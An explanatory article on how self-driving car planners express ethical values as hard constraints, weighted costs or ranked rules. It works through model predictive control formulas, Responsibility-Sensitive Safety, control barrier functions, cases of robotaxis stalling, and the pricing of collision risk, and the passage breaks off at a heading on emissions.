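# Ethical Values in Self-Driving Car Planners as Hard Constraints or Weighted Costs

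## What does a self-driving car's planner optimise, and where can a value enter it?

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that repeatedly chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It typically does this by optimisation. It compares possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each moment, and chooses the one that scores best under a formula that engineers wrote beforehand.

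People want a self-driving car to protect its occupants and everyone around it, obey the law and arrive in reasonable time, but these aims sometimes conflict. To make the car respect a value, an engineer has to express it mathematically. It can be a hard constraint, which no trajectory may violate, or a weighted cost, which the planner trades off against other costs. The same value can produce very different driving depending on which form it takes.

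Engineers in Chris Gerdes's laboratory at Stanford University began to work on this as a design question in the mid-2010s. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) proposed writing ethical principles into ordinary control software as costs or constraints. They likened costs to an ethics of consequences and constraints to an ethics of duties. Their chapter uses a two-term formula and a road with one obstacle, which makes it easy to see how the method works.

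### From sensors to a steering command

Before the car can plan, perception software must turn readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and types. Prediction software then estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, often as several alternative scenarios, and the planner looks for a trajectory that suits those estimates. *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a highway planner that repeatedly computed the cost of staying in its lane and the cost of changing lanes. In one run, staying had the lower cost for the first 7.6 seconds. Then the cost of changing lanes fell below the cost of staying, and the car moved over in about a second and a half.

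Perception errors carry over into the plan. Gerdes and Thornton point out that software cannot classify objects with complete accuracy and may miss details such as a person's posture, so a value that requires fine distinctions between people or vehicles depends on unreliable information.

The highway planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which means planning over a short horizon, carrying out the first step, then planning again. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) gives a compact statement of the problem. At each time step t, the planner looks for the actions a that

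minimise J(x(t), a(t)) + J(x(t+1), a(t+1)) + … + J(x(t+H), a(t+H))

subject to x(k+1) = f(x(k), a(k)) and cⱼ(x(k), a(k)) < 0, for every step k and every constraint j.

The state x includes the car's position and speed, and H is the number of steps in the horizon. The cost function J assigns each trajectory a single number. The function f models how the car moves, which rules out swerves that need more grip than the tyres have. Each cⱼ is a constraint.

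In *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016) describe a planner of this kind that they built at Stanford for X1, a student-built research car. It plans four seconds ahead in thirty steps and re-solves the whole problem a hundred times a second. The car carries out only the first steering command of each solution. In one test, the car approached a hairpin bend at 10 metres per second, too fast to follow the prescribed line. The planner began to adjust about four seconds before the corner and took the car wide around it. When the car's rotation neared the limit of stability, the planner's next solutions turned the wheel back.

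The solver may also miss the best trajectory. For nonlinear problems, it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest cost, and its result can be arbitrarily worse. Brown and colleagues avoid this by simplifying their problem until it is convex, which means roughly that the costs form a single bowl, so any low point the solver finds is the lowest one. The simplification requires their planner to take the speed as given and choose only the steering. When a nonlinear planner does something strange, the cause may be the solver rather than the values someone wrote into the formula.

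### The cost function

Gerdes and Thornton build their cost function from two aims, following a path and steering smoothly:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum covers points along the trajectory. At each point, e is the distance between the trajectory and the desired path, for instance the centre of the lane. Because e is squared, one large departure counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The second sum adds up how much the steering angle δ changes from each step to the next. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each term counts.

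Suppose the planner has two candidates. The first stays close to the path, with squared errors that total 0.1 square metres, but needs 8 degrees of steering changes. The second strays further, with a total of 0.5 square metres, but needs only 3 degrees. With C₁ at 10 and C₂ at 0.5, the first costs 1 + 4 = 5 and the second costs 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the planner chooses the first. Doubling C₂ to 1, with everything else unchanged, raises the costs to 9 and 8, so the planner chooses the second. In general, a higher C₂ makes the car steer more gently but follow the path less closely.

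A weight acts as an exchange rate. With C₁ at 10 and C₂ at 1, one degree of steering change counts as much as a tenth of a square metre of path error. Someone has to set that rate, whether or not they see it as an ethical choice. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might weight passenger comfort more heavily, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians and other vehicles.

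### Hard limits and soft ones

A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted trajectory must satisfy, whatever it costs. Some hard constraints express physics, such as the car's braking ability or turning radius. Others express a boundary that the designers have drawn, such as a ban on trajectories that hit a pedestrian, or on trajectories that cross a double yellow line, the American marking that separates opposing traffic where drivers may not pass. The solver treats both kinds alike. Brown and colleagues keep the car inside the free part of the road with an inequality for each side. If e is the car's sideways position and e_max is the edge of the free space, one of them reads

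e < e_max − w/2 − b

where w is the width of the car and b is the smallest gap the designers will accept. The choice of b is a judgement too. A larger gap gives more room to whatever stands at the edge, and it also leaves fewer trajectories to choose from.

As designers add constraints, they make it more likely that some situation will leave no trajectory that satisfies them all. The planning problem is then infeasible. An infeasible problem has no solution to send to the wheels, and a moving car cannot do without one. Engineers commonly respond with a soft constraint, which the planner may break at a penalty. They add a slack variable σ, never less than zero, that measures how far the trajectory breaks the limit:

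e < e_max − w/2 − b + σ, with W × σ added to the cost

When σ is zero, the original limit applies. When σ is 0.1, the car is ten centimetres beyond the limit and the trajectory carries a penalty of 0.1 × W. A solution now always exists, and the larger W is, the more strongly the planner avoids exceeding the limit.

Brown and colleagues set W at 30,000 for leaving the free space and give squared sideways error a weight of 2. Going ten centimetres beyond the limit therefore adds at least 3,000 to the total, while being a metre off the path at all thirty steps adds 60. They tuned these weights repeatedly in simulation and on the car, and report that small changes make little difference. The orders of magnitude put staying in the safe region first, then following the path, then steering smoothly. Comparing the raw weights can mislead, however, because each multiplies a quantity in its own units.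 Smooth steering has the lowest priority, yet the weight on changes in the front tyres' sideways force, which stands in for steering changes, is 10, higher than the 2 on sideways error. The path-following part of the formula also has a weight of 1,000 on heading errors.

### An obstacle in the lane

Gerdes and Thornton apply these tools to a simulated straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right. The car's task is to drive down the centre of its lane while steering smoothly. While the road is clear, no constraint affects the car's path. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the car can brake to a stop, pass on the left in the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder.

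The planner has to consider passing an obstacle on the left and on the right separately, because a compromise between the two paths hits the obstacle. Brown and colleagues solve one optimisation problem for each side and compare the totals. With n obstacles there can be up to 2ⁿ problems, though a few seconds of ordinary road seldom contain many obstacles.

When both lane boundaries are hard constraints, or crossing them carries a very high penalty, the simulated car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. It has broken no traffic law and hit nothing, but its passengers cannot continue their journey, and it adds to the obstruction for the drivers behind. As long as the boundaries are hard constraints, increasing the weight on mobility cannot get the car moving again.

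Soft boundaries reopen the other two routes. Where the law allows passing, the designers can set a low penalty for crossing the left line so that the car goes round on the left. The ban on collisions remains a hard constraint, so the planner permits this only when no oncoming vehicle is in the way. Where the car cannot see far enough ahead to detect oncoming traffic in time, Gerdes and Thornton would keep the penalty for crossing the left line high, however much the passengers want to move on, and let the car use the shoulder if that is safe. Designers could allow this at speed, to keep traffic flowing, or only after the car has stopped and has no other way to move. *Trajectory Optimization and Situational Analysis Framework for Autonomous Overtaking With Visibility Maximization* (Andersen, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for overtaking unexpected obstacles on two-way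 streets where blind spots hide part of the road.

An example with invented costs shows how the planner's choice changes. Standing still has a cost of 50 for lost progress, and swerving to either side has a cost of 8 for path error and steering, before any penalty for crossing a boundary.

| Treatment of the boundaries | Stop | Pass left | Use shoulder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard | 50 | not permitted | not permitted | car stops |
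| Left line 5, shoulder edge 30 | 50 | 13 | 38 | car passes left |
| Left line 500, shoulder edge 30 | 50 | 508 | 38 | car uses shoulder |

Nothing in the two-term formula corresponds to the figure of 50. A car standing still in the middle of its lane has no path error and makes no steering changes, so stopping would always score best under that formula alone. Gerdes and Thornton do not give the exact formulation of their simulations in the chapter, but they name mobility and traffic flow among the goals that can carry a cost. A planner that is free to brake will go round the obstacle only if waiting has a cost. Whoever sets that cost is judging how much delay to the passengers and the traffic behind them justifies crossing a line on the road.

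### The test on a real car

The Stanford group also tried these design choices on the road. Thornton, Pan and colleagues published the work in a transportation engineering journal as *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes the experiment. An MPC planner steered an autonomous vehicle along a two-lane road with an obstruction and a double yellow line. The design had to balance path tracking, obstacle avoidance and adherence to traffic law.

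Tech Briefs' *Researchers Teach Human Ethics to Autonomous Cars* includes the transcript of a 2016 Stanford video, which describes how a car responds to an obstacle under three settings. When the yellow line is a strict constraint, the car comes to a complete stop, as in the simulation. Under the second setting, the car crosses the line as little as possible and passes very close to the obstacle, which is unpleasant for the person in the passenger seat. Under the third, it moves well into the oncoming lane and leaves plenty of room around the obstacle.

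The close pass has no counterpart among the simulated cases, and it follows from the way a cost function splits differences. Let x be the distance the car goes over the line, and let D be the distance that would leave a comfortable gap to the obstacle. Put a weight W_L on the square of the first and W_O on the square of the shortfall:

cost = W_L × x² + W_O × (D − x)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = D × W_O / (W_L + W_O). If D is one metre and the law's weight, W_L, is nine times the gap's weight, W_O, the car goes ten centimetres over the line, which breaks the law and still leaves the obstacle hardly any room. With equal weights it goes fifty centimetres over, and with the weights reversed it goes ninety. A hard constraint against collision only sets a minimum value for x. This sketch is simpler than anything the laboratory ran on a car, but it shows how two sensible aims can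 combine to produce a manoeuvre that few people would choose.

HeraldNet's *What are the ‘ethics’ of self-driving cars?* describes something close to this. On a cordoned-off street in Palo Alto, where sawhorses and traffic cones simulated a road crew at work, a reporter saw the car veer at the last moment and nearly hit the cones, leaving its passenger slightly shaken.

The tests show that the choice between a limit and a cost, and the size of the cost, affect a physical car's behaviour as they do in simulation. The obstacle was stationary, and the wide pass requires an empty oncoming lane. The tests cannot determine which of the three behaviours is right, because that depends on how much the law, the passenger's comfort and the people near the obstacle ought to count.

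The chapter and the vehicle test are both early work, and planners have changed since. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removes the predefined reference path that the first term of the Stanford formula depends on. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) considers a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Its planner searches a network of short, pre-computed movements and gives obstacle clearance and traffic rules separate weights, whereas the standard version of that planner combined them. With a single shared weight, an engineer who relaxed the rule about the centre line would also have made keeping clear of the cyclist less important.

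### A limit, a weight or a rank

To make respect for the centre line a limit, the designer must specify where the limit lies and what the car should do when it cannot keep to it. A weighted term needs no such threshold, but the designer must decide how much crossing the line counts relative to everything else in the formula, from a jerk of the wheel to a minute's delay. The designer can avoid setting these relative weights by ranking the rules instead. In a strict ranking, or lexicographic order, a lower rule counts only among trajectories that tie on every higher one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) tried two such orders on a car overtaking a stationary vehicle. The planned trajectory stayed inside the lane but passed too close when lane keeping ranked first, and it crossed the line when clearance ranked first.

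## Why make a value a hard constraint, and what happens when the constraints conflict?

Weights act as exchange rates, so a planner that only weighs costs may accept a collision to save time. If scraping a parked car has a cost of 100 and each second of waiting has a cost of 10, the planner will scrape the car to avoid a wait of more than ten seconds. A hard constraint against collisions rules out the scraping trajectory before the planner compares any costs, so no saving in time or comfort can make up for it. Gerdes and Thornton argue for treating collisions this way. Avoiding a collision plainly comes first, however abrupt the steering has to be, and a constraint expresses that priority more directly than making a collision a thousand or a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel.

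A hard constraint also makes the priority visible to outsiders. A regulator who learns that no trajectory may touch a pedestrian knows that this rule takes priority over comfort, speed and everything else in the cost function. If pedestrian clearance instead had a weight of 30,000, the regulator could infer very little from that number without knowing the other weights and their units.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a planner obeys a constraint, whereas test driving gives only statistical evidence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate how much driving that evidence would require. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles an hour, a car would need to drive some 30 million miles to show that it matches that rate, and some 30 billion to show that it is a thousand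 times safer. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a car that averages one fatal accident every N hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of driving N hours without one. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting the test driving again.

### From "do no harm" to "do not collide"

A designer who wants to make human safety a constraint has to decide what the constraint forbids. Gerdes and Thornton start from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They approve of putting human life first, but they think the wording is too demanding for a car. To obey it, the software would have to predict injuries from incomplete sensor data. Because the law also covers inaction, the car would have to sacrifice itself in accidents it could otherwise stay out of.

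They therefore replace harm with collision, and arrive at three rules in order of priority:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. The car should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it means breaking rule 1.
3. The car should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it means breaking rule 1 or 2.

The software only has to sort objects into categories to apply these rules. Gerdes and Thornton judged in 2016 that existing perception systems could do this, with occasional mistakes, but that predicting who would be hurt and how badly was much further off. The rules also avoid a perverse result that the researcher Noah Goodall had pointed out. A planner that minimises expected injury might steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive, which would penalise people for wearing helmets.

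The simplification has a drawback, which Gerdes and Thornton accept. A minor injury to a pedestrian might do society less harm than serious damage to property, yet the order of the rules forbids a car from choosing the injury. They suggest that people might accept some worse outcomes in return for cars that clearly put human life first, since unavoidable collisions should be very rare. The categories are also coarse. A motorcycle falls under rule 2 as a vehicle although, like a bicycle, it has no bodywork to protect its rider. A car can also obey all three rules yet swerve in a way that leaves two other drivers unable to avoid each other. Gerdes and Thornton mention this last case in a footnote and suggest addressing it with communication between vehicles and suitable constraints.

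### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No planner can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because other drivers can cause one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye give the example of a car in the middle of a busy highway with vehicles on every side. It cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and a car forbidden to get into that position would have to stay in the parking lot. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims only to ensure that the car never causes a collision and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm.

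The model formalises five common-sense rules, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind. To keep it, a car needs enough room to stop even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to begin braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at the most.

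For example, suppose two cars are both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

- During the response time, the rear car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres at its original speed and up to 0.25 metres more through acceleration. Its speed is now 16 metres per second.
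- It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop.
- The front car travels 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres before it stops, and that distance counts in the rear car's favour.

The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 39.8 m |
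| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 51.2 m |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the model prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay there until the gap is safe. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions considers one episode at a time. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes too short, the car still has just enough room to stop, because the formula defines the safe distance that way. The proper response therefore prevents a collision and either restores a safe gap or stops the car. Since a stopped car waits for a safe gap, the next episode also starts with one.

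The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. The rear car's brakes must also deliver b_min, and its sensors must measure the gap and the speeds correctly. If every road user met the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents, but a car that shares the road with human drivers cannot count on that. The assumptions also involve a choice of values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a very high b_max covers more of what a front car might do but makes driving extremely defensive. With no limit on b_max, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set these numbers.

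A proof on paper can contain errors. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small one that an engineer at a parts supplier had noticed in the original derivation of the distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later presented a formal version of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and a computer-checked proof that cars following the model do not collide. The proof covers only the longitudinal part of the model, meaning motion along the lane. The project also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors derived from the model to measure how closely simulated driving agrees with it.

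### Control barrier functions

RSS is specific to driving. Control engineers have a more general method of keeping a system within limits, the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain and survey. The designer chooses a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set consists of all the states where h is zero or more. The car stays in the safe set if the planner always chooses an action for which

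dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γ × h, with a positive constant γ. The safety margin h may then shrink quickly while it is large. As it gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

For car-following, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ × v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's own speed and τ is the shortest permitted time gap. Invented numbers show how the condition becomes a limit on acceleration. Let τ be 1.8 seconds and γ be 1 per second. The car travels at 15 metres per second behind a vehicle doing 12, so it must keep at least 27 metres away. Every second the gap closes by 3 metres, and each 1 m/s² of acceleration takes a further 1.8 metres per second off the margin. The condition works out as

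acceleration ≤ (h − 3) / 1.8

With a gap of 39 metres, h is 12 and the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², which hardly restricts it. At 30 metres, h is 3 and the car must not accelerate. At 27 metres, h is zero and the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more.

The condition can act as a filter on an ordinary controller. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the controller's output that satisfies the condition. If the output is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment with small wheeled robots in which barrier functions kept one robot in its lane and at a safe distance behind another. Holding the desired speed was only a soft constraint, so the robot departed from that speed whenever keeping it would have made the gap unsafe.

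The guarantee holds only if the car starts inside the safe set, the equations describe its motion correctly, and the controller's output doesn't jump as the state changes. If noise or a modelling error pushes the car outside the set, the condition that keeps the car inside the set also steers it back. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), a restatement of the theory, separates two easily confused questions, whether any controller could keep the system inside the set and whether a particular controller does. Researchers are also adapting the method to cases where the software has only an uncertain estimate of the system's state, as in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

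The most demanding condition is that some available action must always satisfy the inequality. Suppose the car in the example is 27 metres from a stopped vehicle. The gap now closes at 15 metres per second, and the formula requires braking at 8.3 m/s², more than twice what the RSS example counted on. If the brakes or the road surface cannot provide that, no action satisfies the inequality and the guarantee fails. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, name this as the approach's main limitation, because the optimisation problems easily become infeasible once they include limits on what the car can do.

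Ames and colleagues describe a remedy in which the designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as rapid braking, and defines h at each state as the smallest margin the car would have during the manoeuvre if it began at once. The safe set then contains only states from which the manoeuvre works. The RSS distance uses the same idea, with braking as the manoeuvre. However, the safe set is smaller, and the calculation becomes hard for systems with many variables.

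### When no trajectory is left

Each added constraint can only shrink the set of permitted trajectories, so limits that are each reasonable can together leave none. Suppose that a car must stay in its lane, must not hit anyone, and must not brake harder than 3 m/s², for its passengers' comfort. At 10 m/s, it needs at least 16.7 metres to stop within that braking limit. If a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead, no trajectory satisfies all three constraints. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car in 12.5 metres, so the problem is infeasible only because the designers made comfort a hard constraint, as they did safety.

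Careful definitions can prevent some conflicts. In the single-lane version of RSS, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the lowest. Since these limits can only require the car to slow down, obeying the lowest always satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if the model also required a car to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. They leave that duty out, so the rear driver alone is responsible for the gap.

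Uncertainty about other people makes infeasibility more likely. A pedestrian on the kerb could be in many places three seconds from now. If the planner must avoid all those places, and do the same for everyone else nearby, the forbidden regions can merge until they cover the whole road ahead. The only plan left is to stand still, even though people would have made room. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a version of it on the highway, in which a car changes lanes only when it finds a gap so large that no other driver has to adjust. That rule is careful and logically consistent, but in most societies a car that followed it would block traffic.

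A planner can escape some of these situations by predicting how others will respond to the car, for instance that a driver in the next lane will slow down to let it in. The car's safety then depends partly on that driver's cooperation. RSS handles this by specifying what the car may reasonably assume about others.

### Relaxing constraints in a fixed order

Slack variables keep such problems solvable, but they do not by themselves determine which constraint the planner violates. Gerdes and Thornton would enforce their three rules through penalties of different sizes, so even the ban on hitting a pedestrian is absolute only while the planner can satisfy all the constraints together. Designers can instead decide in advance which constraints the planner may violate, and in what order. In Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, for example, a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid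 an object that suddenly appears in its path, even if this breaks the rules on lane lines and shoulders, provided that it does not cause another crash.

Two related papers from 2025, by overlapping teams at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy, build a fixed order of priority among constraints into MPC. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a planner that already has a safety proof. At each step, the planner plans one second of driving in detail, plus a continuation of up to five seconds in total that ends with the car stopped. If the car has a safe way to stop at one step, it still has one at the next, as long as nothing is closer than the planner predicted. But pedestrians do not always move as predicted.

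Their method handles such surprises in two stages. It keeps the collision limit hard and first calculates the smallest relaxation of the adjustable limits that makes the problem feasible again. Then it plans the trajectory under the relaxed limits. The designers specify which limits may be relaxed and in what order. Here the method first relaxes the limit on jerk (how abruptly the braking changes), then the limit on how hard the car brakes. Because solving both stages takes time, trained neural networks estimate whether a given relaxation will be enough and how large it must be.

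In the simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk, and after 2.5 seconds a pedestrian is suddenly a metre closer than predicted. Relaxing only the jerk limit is not enough, so the planner also relaxes the braking limit. At about 3.6 seconds, relaxing only the jerk limit is enough again, and the planner restores the normal braking limit. The car stops without hitting the pedestrian. Solving the optimisation problems exactly also stops the car in time, but takes longer.

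Quan and colleagues compared this with ordinary slack variables under two sets of penalty weights. With one set, the planner mainly relaxed the jerk limit, similar to their own results, but with the other it mainly relaxed the braking limit. They conclude that tuning weights cannot guarantee a strict order, and that the right weights are harder to find with more slack variables.

The second paper, *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025), simulates two highway scenarios built from recorded traffic. In the first, a vehicle cuts in from the left. The planner checks whether giving up only its normal following distance is enough. It isn't, so the planner also brakes harder than the comfort limit allows, then restores the gap with gentle braking once the danger has passed. In the second, a vehicle cuts in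 so abruptly that neither relaxation would prevent a crash. The planner instead relaxes its limits on sideways acceleration and jerk, and moves into the left lane.

Prignoli and colleagues use the same form of time gap as Ames and colleagues to prevent collisions, a distance that grows in proportion to speed. Ames and colleagues enforce the gap as a hard constraint, whereas Prignoli and colleagues strictly enforce only the ban on contact and let the planner give up the gap in an emergency. Making the gap a hard constraint gives earlier protection but more often leaves the planner with no permitted trajectory.

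Both 2025 papers report simulations with a single other road user, and the pedestrian test involves only braking. Their safety proofs also hold only if surprises and neural network errors stay within certain limits. When a surprise exceeds its limit, the published algorithm reports a failure and exits. On a real road, another system would then have to take over, usually by stopping the car.

### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

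On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless Waymo taxis froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

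According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars hindered emergency services. The stoppages delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. This figure counts stoppages, and one car can stop more than once. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

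Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before proceeding. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. The company said it was updating the software with information about power cuts so that the cars would cross dark intersections more decisively.

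The public accounts do not show whether a hard constraint in the planner kept any of these cars from moving. A rule against entering a dark intersection without confirmation would have that effect, but so would a high cost on uncertainty or a separate program that overrides the planner. Smith, a legal scholar, offers several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labels them as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless links, requests for help might have been badly managed, or the cars might have rejected everything that remote staff suggested. The last would be the closest to an infeasible planning problem, because every proposed way out would break some limit. Smith also criticises Waymo for not explaining specifically what happened and why.

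Later hearings added detail about the effects but little about the cause. At the state regulator's conference in January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that he otherwise largely repeated earlier statements. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, concedes in its filing that San Francisco's records cannot give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected the emergency response.

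Autonomous systems often stop when uncertain and request remote help, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Stopping works for one car, but thousands of stopped cars are a problem in themselves. City officials documented dozens of unexpected stops by autonomous vehicles in the months before August 2023, when the regulator approved Waymo's commercial service.

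The stoppages continued in 2026, for more than one reason. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the holiday, a problem unrelated to how a planner represents values. In November, several cars stalled in traffic as heavy rain flooded some of the city's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a fleet in 15 American cities that keeps encountering situations it is not prepared to handle.

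Cars have also failed to stop when they should have. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a November 2026 software recall over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. In one incident, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Police officers sometimes need drivers to ignore posted rules, so a car that treats both signs and officers' directions as absolute can face contradictory constraints. Hogan does not report how Waymo's software ranks them.

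In the proofs, Quan and colleagues' planner treats the car as safe whenever it has stopped within its limits, and the proper response in RSS can end with the car stopped. Neither definition depends on where the car stops. During the blackout, cars that had hit nobody still held up an ambulance. Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard to the industry's definition of a safe fallback. In his view, if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Designers could add such a standard to the planner by counting a stop as safe only if the car is out of the way of traffic. This extra constraint would leave the planner with fewer places to stop in a crowded street.

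## What happens to safety or emissions when they are weighed against other goals?

A designer can penalize stopping in a traffic lane instead of forbidding it. A stop at the kerb might carry a penalty of 5 and a stop in a lane 50, plus a little more for every minute it lasts. The car could still stop in the lane when it had nowhere better to go, but it would leave once another option had a lower penalty.

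Weighted costs suit much of driving because every moving car carries some risk. If a planner put any reduction in risk ahead of all other goals, it would choose 29 km/h over 30, then 28 over 29, and so on until the car stopped. When it weighs risk against time, a tiny gain in safety does not justify an hour's delay, but a large gain still can. A weighted sum also works when every option is bad, because the planner can still choose the one with the lowest total cost.

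Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, contrasts this kind of decision with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes a single choice with known outcomes, whereas a self-driving car makes a long series of choices based on probabilities. Its designers also have to settle mundane conflicts, such as between saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Roff thinks it absurd to place a moral duty not to kill on the car, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall makes the related point that even simple manoeuvres require an ethical judgement about whether the risk to the car and to others is acceptable.

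### The price of a collision

Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to each second of delay. A manoeuvre with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision then has an expected cost of 10, so the planner accepts it if it saves more than 10 seconds. A fleet that did this a thousand times, saving just over 10 seconds each time, would save about 2.8 hours and have one crash on average. Raising the collision cost makes the planner more careful, but it will still accept some risk of a collision if that saves enough time.

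| Cost of a collision, if a second of delay costs 1 | Highest risk accepted to save 10 seconds | Delay that counts as much as one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 11.6 days |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 3.2 years |

Government agencies use such rates too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point to the "value of statistical life", a price put on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If an hour of travel is worth $20, one death counts as much as 580,000 hours of delay, or about 66 years. On the scale in the table, a fatal collision would have a cost of roughly 2 billion.

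Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers can add the terms up without inventing weights. They argue that a correctly weighted fuel term would hardly affect the number of collisions. For example, if a gentler manoeuvre saved 5 cents of fuel and each death were priced at $11.6 million, the planner would reject the manoeuvre if it added a risk of death above about 1 in 230 million. They offer this as a direction for research and knew of no driving system that used it. Designers would still have to make ethical judgements when setting the prices. Many outcomes have no market price, and what people would pay to avoid them depends partly on what they can afford.

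### Emissions in the cost function

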